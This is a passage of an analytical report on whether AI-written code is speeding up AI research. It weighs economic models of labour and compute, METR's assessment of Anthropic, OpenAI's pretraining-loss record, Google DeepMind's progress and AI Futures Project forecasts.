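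The figures deserve little trust. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Any constant ratio would give the same estimates, but a ratio that changed over time would alter them. In effect, they assumed that the number of possible frontier-sized experiments had stayed the same for a decade, and they warn that this could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, so the ratio is uncertain even for a single year.

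Whitfill and Wu report similar results when they vary the data, except that their first estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, when they price compute differently. The estimate based on frontier-sized experiments stays close to zero in most of the checks. It is also preferable because allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ if raw compute were the right measure, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to near zero.

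Separate research at the University of Chicago's XLab supports the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), published in an Epoch AI newsletter, reports that the algorithmic improvements that add most to large models' abilities are the ones that take the most compute to find and confirm.

### Does compute become a limit early or late?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the fullest case that compute would not stop a software intelligence explosion until late. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates of σ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. One well-known study of American manufacturing found a σ of 0.7. Applied directly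 to AI research, that estimate implies that research on a fixed stock of chips could never go more than about six times as fast.

Davidson finds this ceiling implausibly low. A company with unlimited excellent researchers could run experiments more efficiently in the ways Forethought's interviewees described, generate better ideas, and improve every part of its software. After working through such possibilities and talking to AI researchers, Davidson concludes that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1.

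This uses a judgment about the answer to choose the number that produces it. Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, as at least one of Forethought's interviewees nearly did.

Other arguments don't depend on guessing the ceiling. Economists have mostly estimated σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because companies need time to reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful, but AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

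The economic estimates also consider the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is roughly right, quality of judgment matters far more than the amount of code, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

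Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. Both inputs then grow together, and compute isn't really fixed.

A sceptic could object that the size of experiments must keep pace with frontier training runs, as Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes. Davidson replies that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

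That is a good argument against the strictest version of the compute limit. It is weaker against a milder version, because total compute and the number of researchers also grew enormously over the same decade, and either could have kept progress going. Some algorithms also help only in large models, so part of the progress credited to algorithms may have needed bigger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without.

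Davidson gives most weight to the argument that not all progress needs compute-heavy experiments. Better scaffolding, for example, takes little compute. Davidson argues that companies would put their labour into whichever approach compute limits least, so compute prevents an intelligence explosion only if it blocks every approach. But an approach that needs little compute must also produce enough progress to matter, and nobody has shown how much scaffolding alone can produce.

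Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. At the most likely values of σ, compute would barely limit progress until AI labour was around 100,000 times the human contribution. The probability range is wide because Davidson also takes seriously the possibility that compute becomes a limit much earlier.

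### Returns to research effort

Even with plenty of compute, progress could slow because the easy discoveries come first. Economists describe this with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, where doubling research effort eventually makes software 2^r times as good. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers. Each round of improvement then comes faster than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each round takes longer and the acceleration fades.

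Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the growth of published papers and the growth in software efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large, with two of the three 90% intervals extending below 1 and the widest running from 0.38 to 2.71.

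Chan and colleagues calculate how much such values would speed up progress if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. With the average of the three estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The figure of a year and a half depends on averages which imply that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time produces about 2.6 times as many improvements. This is odd, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu assume that doubling the effort at most doubles the rate of improvement. Applying that limit while keeping the same average returns lengthens the year and a half to nearly two years, which is still extremely fast.

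Compute makes a much bigger difference. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from a period when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing, but a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a roughly fixed number of chips. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, fixing compute multiplies r by labour's exponent. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one third, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all below 1, so the loop fades out. With Greenblatt's 0.55, they become 0.66 to 1.05, and only the top of the range reaches 1. If Davidson is right that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need, some or all of the reduction in r disappears.

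A loop that ran through coding alone would be weaker still. If coding is half of labour and a is 0.55, code's exponent is 0.275, and the loop would speed itself up only if r were above 3.6, which is higher than all three intervals. In this simple model, AI that only gets better at writing code speeds up research, perhaps a lot, but can't start a self-sustaining acceleration.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that rapid growth in compute probably made software progress look better than it was, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

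Ho and Whitfill describe a second method that uses OpenAI's growth in staff, compute and software efficiency instead of papers. Dividing their figure for output growth by their figure for input growth gives an r of about 0.96 before any correction for fixed compute. So the choice of data alone can change whether r implies acceleration or fading.

### How strong the feedback is now

Full automation is still hypothetical, so it is also worth asking how strong the loop is today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break it into three links and multiply them:

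returns to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms

If the product of the three links is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. The first link, the returns to research, is set at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last link is estimated at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The middle link therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each one-point rise in the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

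They estimate the actual gain by spreading the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point. An average of 15% would have required a more than ninefold increase over those 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers people's work rather than research as a whole. Putting the fourfold figure through Greenblatt's formula lowers the estimate to about 5% per point. But these are averages over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than older ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

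An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose AI mainly improves the low-level code that runs on chips, because a program can check the result automatically. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can get at most twice as efficient, and then progress depends again on whatever AI doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It seems likely if AI is much better at coding than at the rest of research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) make a similar point by comparing AI to a robot that helps pick apples, since many observers think today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit.

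Gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability also affect the loop differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Efficiency gains let a company do more of the work AI can already handle, while capability gains reduce the number of tasks that require people. Because the tasks are complements, running more copies of a good coder soon makes the human tasks the bottleneck. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking.

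Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper with others, discuss its lessons in a short METR note with the same title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They say the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They list many ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They therefore can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they describe their numbers as a very loose first draft.

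### Data that would narrow the estimates

AI companies could supply several of the missing numbers without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research spending goes to people, to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI systems that do research. No public figures exist for the last category, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. To estimate how code and other work combine into research labour, Kwa would like to know what share of their time Anthropic's staff now spend coding. If that share is about the same as before they used AI, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is close to 1.

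A survey of research managers would be the cheapest way to learn how labour and compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help to set the weights, but doubling is too small a change to reveal the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers gives 1.41 times the progress in a Cobb-Douglas model and 1.33 times when σ is 0.5, and managers can't estimate progress that precisely. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two models much better, since they would predict 3.2 and 1.8 times the progress, but managers would have less experience to draw on.

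The best evidence would come from randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing what they discover. That is expensive, but a company could vary the supply of AI agents instead of people. Ho and Whitfill propose similar trials. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, the question on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates diverged. Only a few companies could run those tests, because testing a method at full scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

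Results from such trials might not hold for later models. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, a commentary on Cunningham and Shetty's work, argues that experiments in the next year or two would involve AI that can't yet do all of AI research. Returns to such agents would diminish as they used up the tasks they could do, even if a later model that could do every task would set off an explosion.

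## What happened at AI companies once AI wrote most of the code

No company has published a trial of that kind, but 2026 provided a rough substitute. Over about a year, engineers at the leading AI companies handed most of their coding to AI. If coding had been the bottleneck, models should have begun to improve much faster, and something else should now be limiting research.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reports that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026 and that the amount of code each engineer merges per day has risen eightfold. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. It adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more code, so they have little reason to inflate the number.

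The 80% figure is even less informative about output. If engineers write as much by hand as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 80% and output has risen fivefold. If Claude only replaces lines that people would have typed anyway, its share can reach 80% while output stays the same.

Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures, which the company published days after filing to go public. A 52-fold speedup of the code that trains Anthropic's real models would have been like getting 52 times as many chips, but the gain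 there was presumably far smaller because engineers had already spent years making that code efficient.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether research sped up too. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

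METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

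The result depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower result. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

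A single unusually good model could also look like an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that scores for the public models alone would fit one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Scores for unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend, because the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 as Anthropic added newer internal models.

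*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than usual for that model, in which case progress could later slow again. METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. This is harder to dismiss because the benchmarks are nearly saturated and a few remaining hard questions can move the score.

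METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, which fits the timing of the code figures. Anthropic's engineers were then merging only about 2.5 times as much code as they once had, and an idea takes months to get from working code to a finished model. Coding agents therefore can't easily explain a faster pace that had already begun in October.

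Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report expressed even less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had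 already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid giving useful information to other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in working out how much coding had been limiting research. Even the full report might not settle this, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

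METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### Running short of ideas and chips

Researcher A, whom METR interviewed, reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The remark appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of an essay on METR's report. Another researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A third said that "claudification", or handing work to Claude, allowed many more experiments to run at the same time.

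These remarks describe the process Forethought's interviewees had predicted for small experiments. Testing all ten ideas takes ten runs instead of one, so easier coding also creates demand for chips.

Three remarks from about fifteen interviews don't establish what limits a whole company, and the essay's writer chose them to support an argument about compute. They are still better evidence on this point than the 2024 interviews, because these researchers were describing their current work and didn't have to imagine agents that could code.

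METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes its finding as no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that period. Researcher A's remark is consistent with this, because compute can be the bottleneck, leaving a researcher short of chips every day, while the company still buys enough new ones to keep research accelerating.

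A shortage of ideas is different because Anthropic can't buy them from a supplier. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers told it of "signs of life" suggesting that this could come soon. In October 2026, people were still deciding what mattered most, and AI was carrying out more of their decisions.

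### Working backwards to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling of progress and asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce it.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from better algorithms. Suppose a company used to make three units of progress a year, two from algorithms and one from training compute. To double that to six, it now needs five from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. If algorithms used to supply only half of the progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused.

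Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, so algorithms that improve two to three times as fast imply about a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a company must double its research effort every year to keep a steady pace. If it moves twice as fast, it uses up a year's worth of easy discoveries in six months, so its effort has to double every six months. Hiring and new chips supply one of the two doublings each year, and AI has to supply the other. An uplift that doubles progress at the start is therefore too small several months later. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason and calls it very uncertain.

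Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Cotra notes how well the two figures agree.

The agreement depends on the weight of labour in the formula, which nobody has measured. The table shows the uplift needed for different weights, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
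|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Companies' spending suggests the lowest exponent. With that exponent, a twelvefold uplift would be enough only if algorithms had to improve no more than about twice as fast. In April, Anthropic estimated an even higher requirement, a productivity gain of about 40 times to double overall progress. If progress responds to productivity in the same way at every size of gain, twelvefold productivity would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

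As with April's fourfold estimate, outsiders don't know exactly what people meant by the staff figure. Someone who now runs ten experiments instead of one may well answer "ten times", even if the best of the ten is only somewhat better than the one they would have chosen. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had earlier expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

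If the uplift is about 10, AI must be doing far more than writing code. In Kwa's model, where coding used to take half of researchers' time, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.83. To reach 10, researchers would also have to do 12.5 times as much of everything else, such as planning experiments, reading papers and interpreting results. Even if code output had grown 20-fold by October, all other work would have needed to grow fivefold. Some of that is believable, since an agent can also summarise papers and plot results. But Anthropic said in July that the speedup was concentrated in engineering, which is hard to reconcile with such large gains elsewhere.

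### More chips as well as more code

Researchers may instead have sped up much less than tenfold, with Anthropic also giving them more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR credited AI with gains that partly came from experiment compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not the possibility that Anthropic had put more chips into testing ideas.

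Tadepalli's argument starts from a company's incentives. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. A company that spends its money sensibly should respond by increasing experiment compute K times as well. With Greenblatt's exponents, research then speeds up by:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

By this measure, AI labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and the added compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies these shares to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. The result is 44% for AI labour, 36% for experiment compute, and the remaining 20% for METR's other factors.

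If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, METR's guessed percentage means AI multiplied the pace by about 1.67. Tadepalli's percentages mean AI multiplied it by about 1.33, additional experiment compute by about 1.26 and other causes by about 1.14, for a combined multiple of 1.9.

Under this argument, Cotra's calculation also requires much less uplift. If experiment compute grows in step with researchers' productivity, making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires an uplift of only 2.5 to 3, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI's ability to write code might therefore be enough for Anthropic's acceleration, provided that the company bought enough chips to make use of it.

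Whether Anthropic did so is the weakest part of the argument, because Tadepalli infers the increase from what a sensible company would do. The model shows how much depends on it. If experiment compute grew by K^x, AI's share of the combined gain is:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

If Anthropic made the model's full recommended increase (x = 1), the share is 55%. For the share to reach METR's 80%, x must be about 0.3, which means Anthropic made less than a third of that increase. Tadepalli finds it very hard to believe that Anthropic would still be so far short a full year into the acceleration, since dividing compute is among the most important decisions a frontier company makes.

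Chips could have become so expensive that it made sense for companies to hold back from buying more. In the model, each additional chip costs the same, but a company may have to pay more for a rushed order or take chips away from paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%. If labour and compute are stronger complements than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. A labour exponent of about 0.9 would also be consistent with METR's figure, but companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, which suggests a lower exponent.

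Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It could afford this partly because its revenue, as calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had been growing about tenfold a year.

But steady growth in experiment compute, even if fast, can't explain why the pace of progress later doubled. If experiment compute had been quadrupling every year since 2023, the earlier pace already reflected that growth. Tadepalli's argument requires experiment compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Total spending doesn't show whether it did, because it includes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the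 company allocates compute and gives a first snapshot. A record that went back to 2024 and listed experiment compute separately would test the argument directly.

Tadepalli may also subtract some compute twice, because METR could already have counted part of the growth in experiment compute among the other factors that make up its 20%. And if Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was the original cause of the whole gain. METR's 80% could then be right if the question is how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. Tadepalli's 44% estimates how much AI would have achieved if the company had bought no additional chips, which is closer to the question about bottlenecks. For that reason, Tadepalli thinks the result favours regulating research compute.

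### A straight line at Google DeepMind

Anthropic's experience might not be typical. According to Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, AI's share of code was over 75%, not far below Anthropic's, yet models kept improving at about the same pace as before.

This is the clearest evidence against the view that research speeds up sharply once AI writes the code, but it is weaker evidence that AI coding had no effect. Google's engineers may have used AI to write code they would have written anyway, so that the amount of code rose much less than at Anthropic. Improvements also take months to reach a finished model. And if ideas were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so a straight trend line could itself be a result of AI's help.

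Another possibility is that coding was never the main limit at Google. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Gemini, said in 2024 that compute and research taste held the work back more than engineering did. Agents would help such a team somewhat, mostly with small experiments, but the team would soon be waiting for chips again. Comparing the two companies can't establish this, because they measure capabilities differently and METR has not done a similar study at Google.

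### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text, a measure of progress that doesn't rely on benchmark questions. A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage of training, before a company turns it into an assistant. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

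The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. For each token in a text, it takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

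In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, one for the period up to February 2026 and one for the months since. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the one before.

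A sevenfold change is much larger than METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the earlier period is worth checking. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as the first fitted line implies for three and a half years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so most of the improvement in that first period seems to have come near its beginning, followed by a long stretch of slow progress. During that stretch, OpenAI may have been releasing smaller, cheaper models or focusing on later stages of training. The pace in 2026 looks much less unusual when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

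Loss also falls when a company trains a bigger model on more data, even if its research hasn't improved. The dates and scores alone therefore don't show how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train each of the 13 models would show whether that is true at OpenAI.

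An apparent acceleration can also come from a new training method and be limited to the tasks that method targets. Epoch AI had earlier found that capabilities sped up on three of four measures at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies trained these models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions.

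That can't explain OpenAI's result so easily, because chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Something improved in pretraining. But the test text comes from OpenAI's codebase, and a company that trained its models on more code would lower its loss on that text faster than its loss on other kinds of writing.

OpenAI's expectations for next year suggest that it attributes little of the fall to discoveries made by AI. Pachocki's post says that AI could conceivably begin to produce an avalanche of results in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. If that is still to come, AI probably contributed in more ordinary ways in 2026, such as writing the code for people's experiments and running more of them.

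Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for AI. A proof needs no training runs, and a computer can check it, so a model that reasons well can make progress without waiting for experiments. In August 2026, METR staff looked for signs of faster discovery in public records from mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms, which don't rely on benchmarks or self-reports. Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, but companies keep their most valuable ones secret, so a count of published discoveries would miss them.

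### Explanations that survive

Code was not the only important limit on progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, while the pace of progress roughly doubled by most estimates. Even if three quarters of the added code was worthless, useful code would still have increased 2.75-fold, more than the acceleration METR measured. Google DeepMind's straight trend line would be even harder to explain if code were the only important limit.

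It has also become hard to argue that coding made no difference. Researchers at Anthropic say that AI-written code lets them run many more experiments, and METR, which has seen the redacted evidence, thinks AI causes most of the acceleration. The strongest remaining counterargument is that progress never really sped up. METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration is 1.1, the benchmarks are nearly saturated, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But OpenAI's loss record has neither of the first two weaknesses and also shows faster progress in 2026. Measurement error could explain both results only if different errors occurred at the two companies at about the same time.

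Larger training runs could explain much of the change at OpenAI. METR is confident that they don't explain much of the change at Anthropic, and its judgment is the best evidence available because it saw compute figures that the public can't see.

The explanation that needs the fewest new assumptions is that AI made code faster to produce, researchers tested more ideas, and the company found the chips to run them. As a rough check, Greenblatt's formula implies that eight times as much code would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, with no unusual growth in experiment compute. This is between the 1.33 that Tadepalli's split attributes to AI and the 1.67 that METR's guess implies. If the code is much less useful than its volume suggests, and the uplift is only the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed in April, the formula gives about 1.2. More of the speedup must then come from additional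 chips or help with other work.

A stronger version, in which AI now speeds up nearly everything researchers do, also remains possible. It fits the staff's twelvefold estimate and Cotra's calculation, and models' recent gains on tests of research judgment make it more plausible than it was in the spring. A chip shortage should have different effects under the two versions. If Anthropic's progress came mostly from easily produced code and added compute, it should slow noticeably when the company's experiment compute stops growing quickly. If AI has also become good at choosing experiments, researchers could get more from the chips they have, and the slowdown should be milder.

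## How forecasting groups treat coding, research judgment and compute

Forecasters who predict when AI will take over AI research must decide what will hold the work back once AI writes all the code. The main candidates are research judgment and chips. Assumptions about them can move a predicted date by years.

### A superhuman coder comes first

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published some of the most detailed forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI passes four milestones. Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is the number of times faster AI algorithms would improve than if people did the research without AI.

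| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineers, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researchers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all mental work, far better than any person | 2,000 |

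The first multiplier is modest for a company with almost unlimited programming labour, because people would still choose the experiments, which would still need chips. Automating the rest of research, including that choice, adds another factor of five. Coding therefore starts the acceleration in this scenario, but most of the eventual speedup comes from later steps.

The forecasters dated each step by estimating how long people would need without AI and dividing that time by the multiplier. If people would take four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the step would take about ten months at five times the pace, or less if the multiplier rises along the way.

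The scenario is set in 2027 because the group thought that was the single most likely year, though its median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Newman objected, citing Amdahl's law, that tasks AI can't yet do would hold back all the rest. The multipliers partly answer this, since they assign coding only a fivefold gain, and the larger figures apply once AI can do every research task and no human step slows things down. The group also argued that better choice of experiments could more than double progress by itself. But the objection still applies to the years before full automation, when AI does some tasks and people do the others, and the group later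 changed its mind about that period.

### Judgment and chips in the December 2025 model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is the group's attempt to model these steps more carefully. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, and the third covers what happens after people are no longer needed. In all three stages, research effort is a product:

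research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model calculates experiment throughput from coding labour and experiment compute, using the same kind of formula as the economic models. It uses an elasticity of substitution between them of about 0.87, so each is somewhat more useful when the other is plentiful. It also assumes diminishing returns to both labour and chips, so ten times the labour counts as only about 3.2 times as much.

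If labour and compute had equal weights, ten times the coding labour would multiply throughput by about 1.7, and a hundred times the labour would multiply it by 2.9. Ten times the chips would double it. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the research judgment of a typical one. Raising typical judgment to that level would therefore help more than a hundredfold increase in coding labour.

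The weights are very uncertain, though. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201. At the low end, compute limits research so tightly that automating all coding only doubles its pace. At the high end, automating all coding could cause enormous changes even if research judgment didn't improve.

The model estimates AI's research taste by placing it on the range of human ability. Each standard deviation above the typical researcher multiplies the value of someone's choices by about 1.5. In the model, AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Nobody had measured AI's research taste directly, so the forecasters based this rate on how quickly AI had improved on other measures. They also surveyed 12 people about how much researchers differ. *TasteVal* has since measured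 AI's taste directly, at least for narrow tasks with a clear score.

Within the human range, the estimate at least concerns levels of research taste that people have observed. If the same rule held beyond that range, an AI nine standard deviations above the typical researcher would have about 45 times that researcher's taste. The model includes an upper limit that lowers such figures, but there is no evidence about where that limit is.

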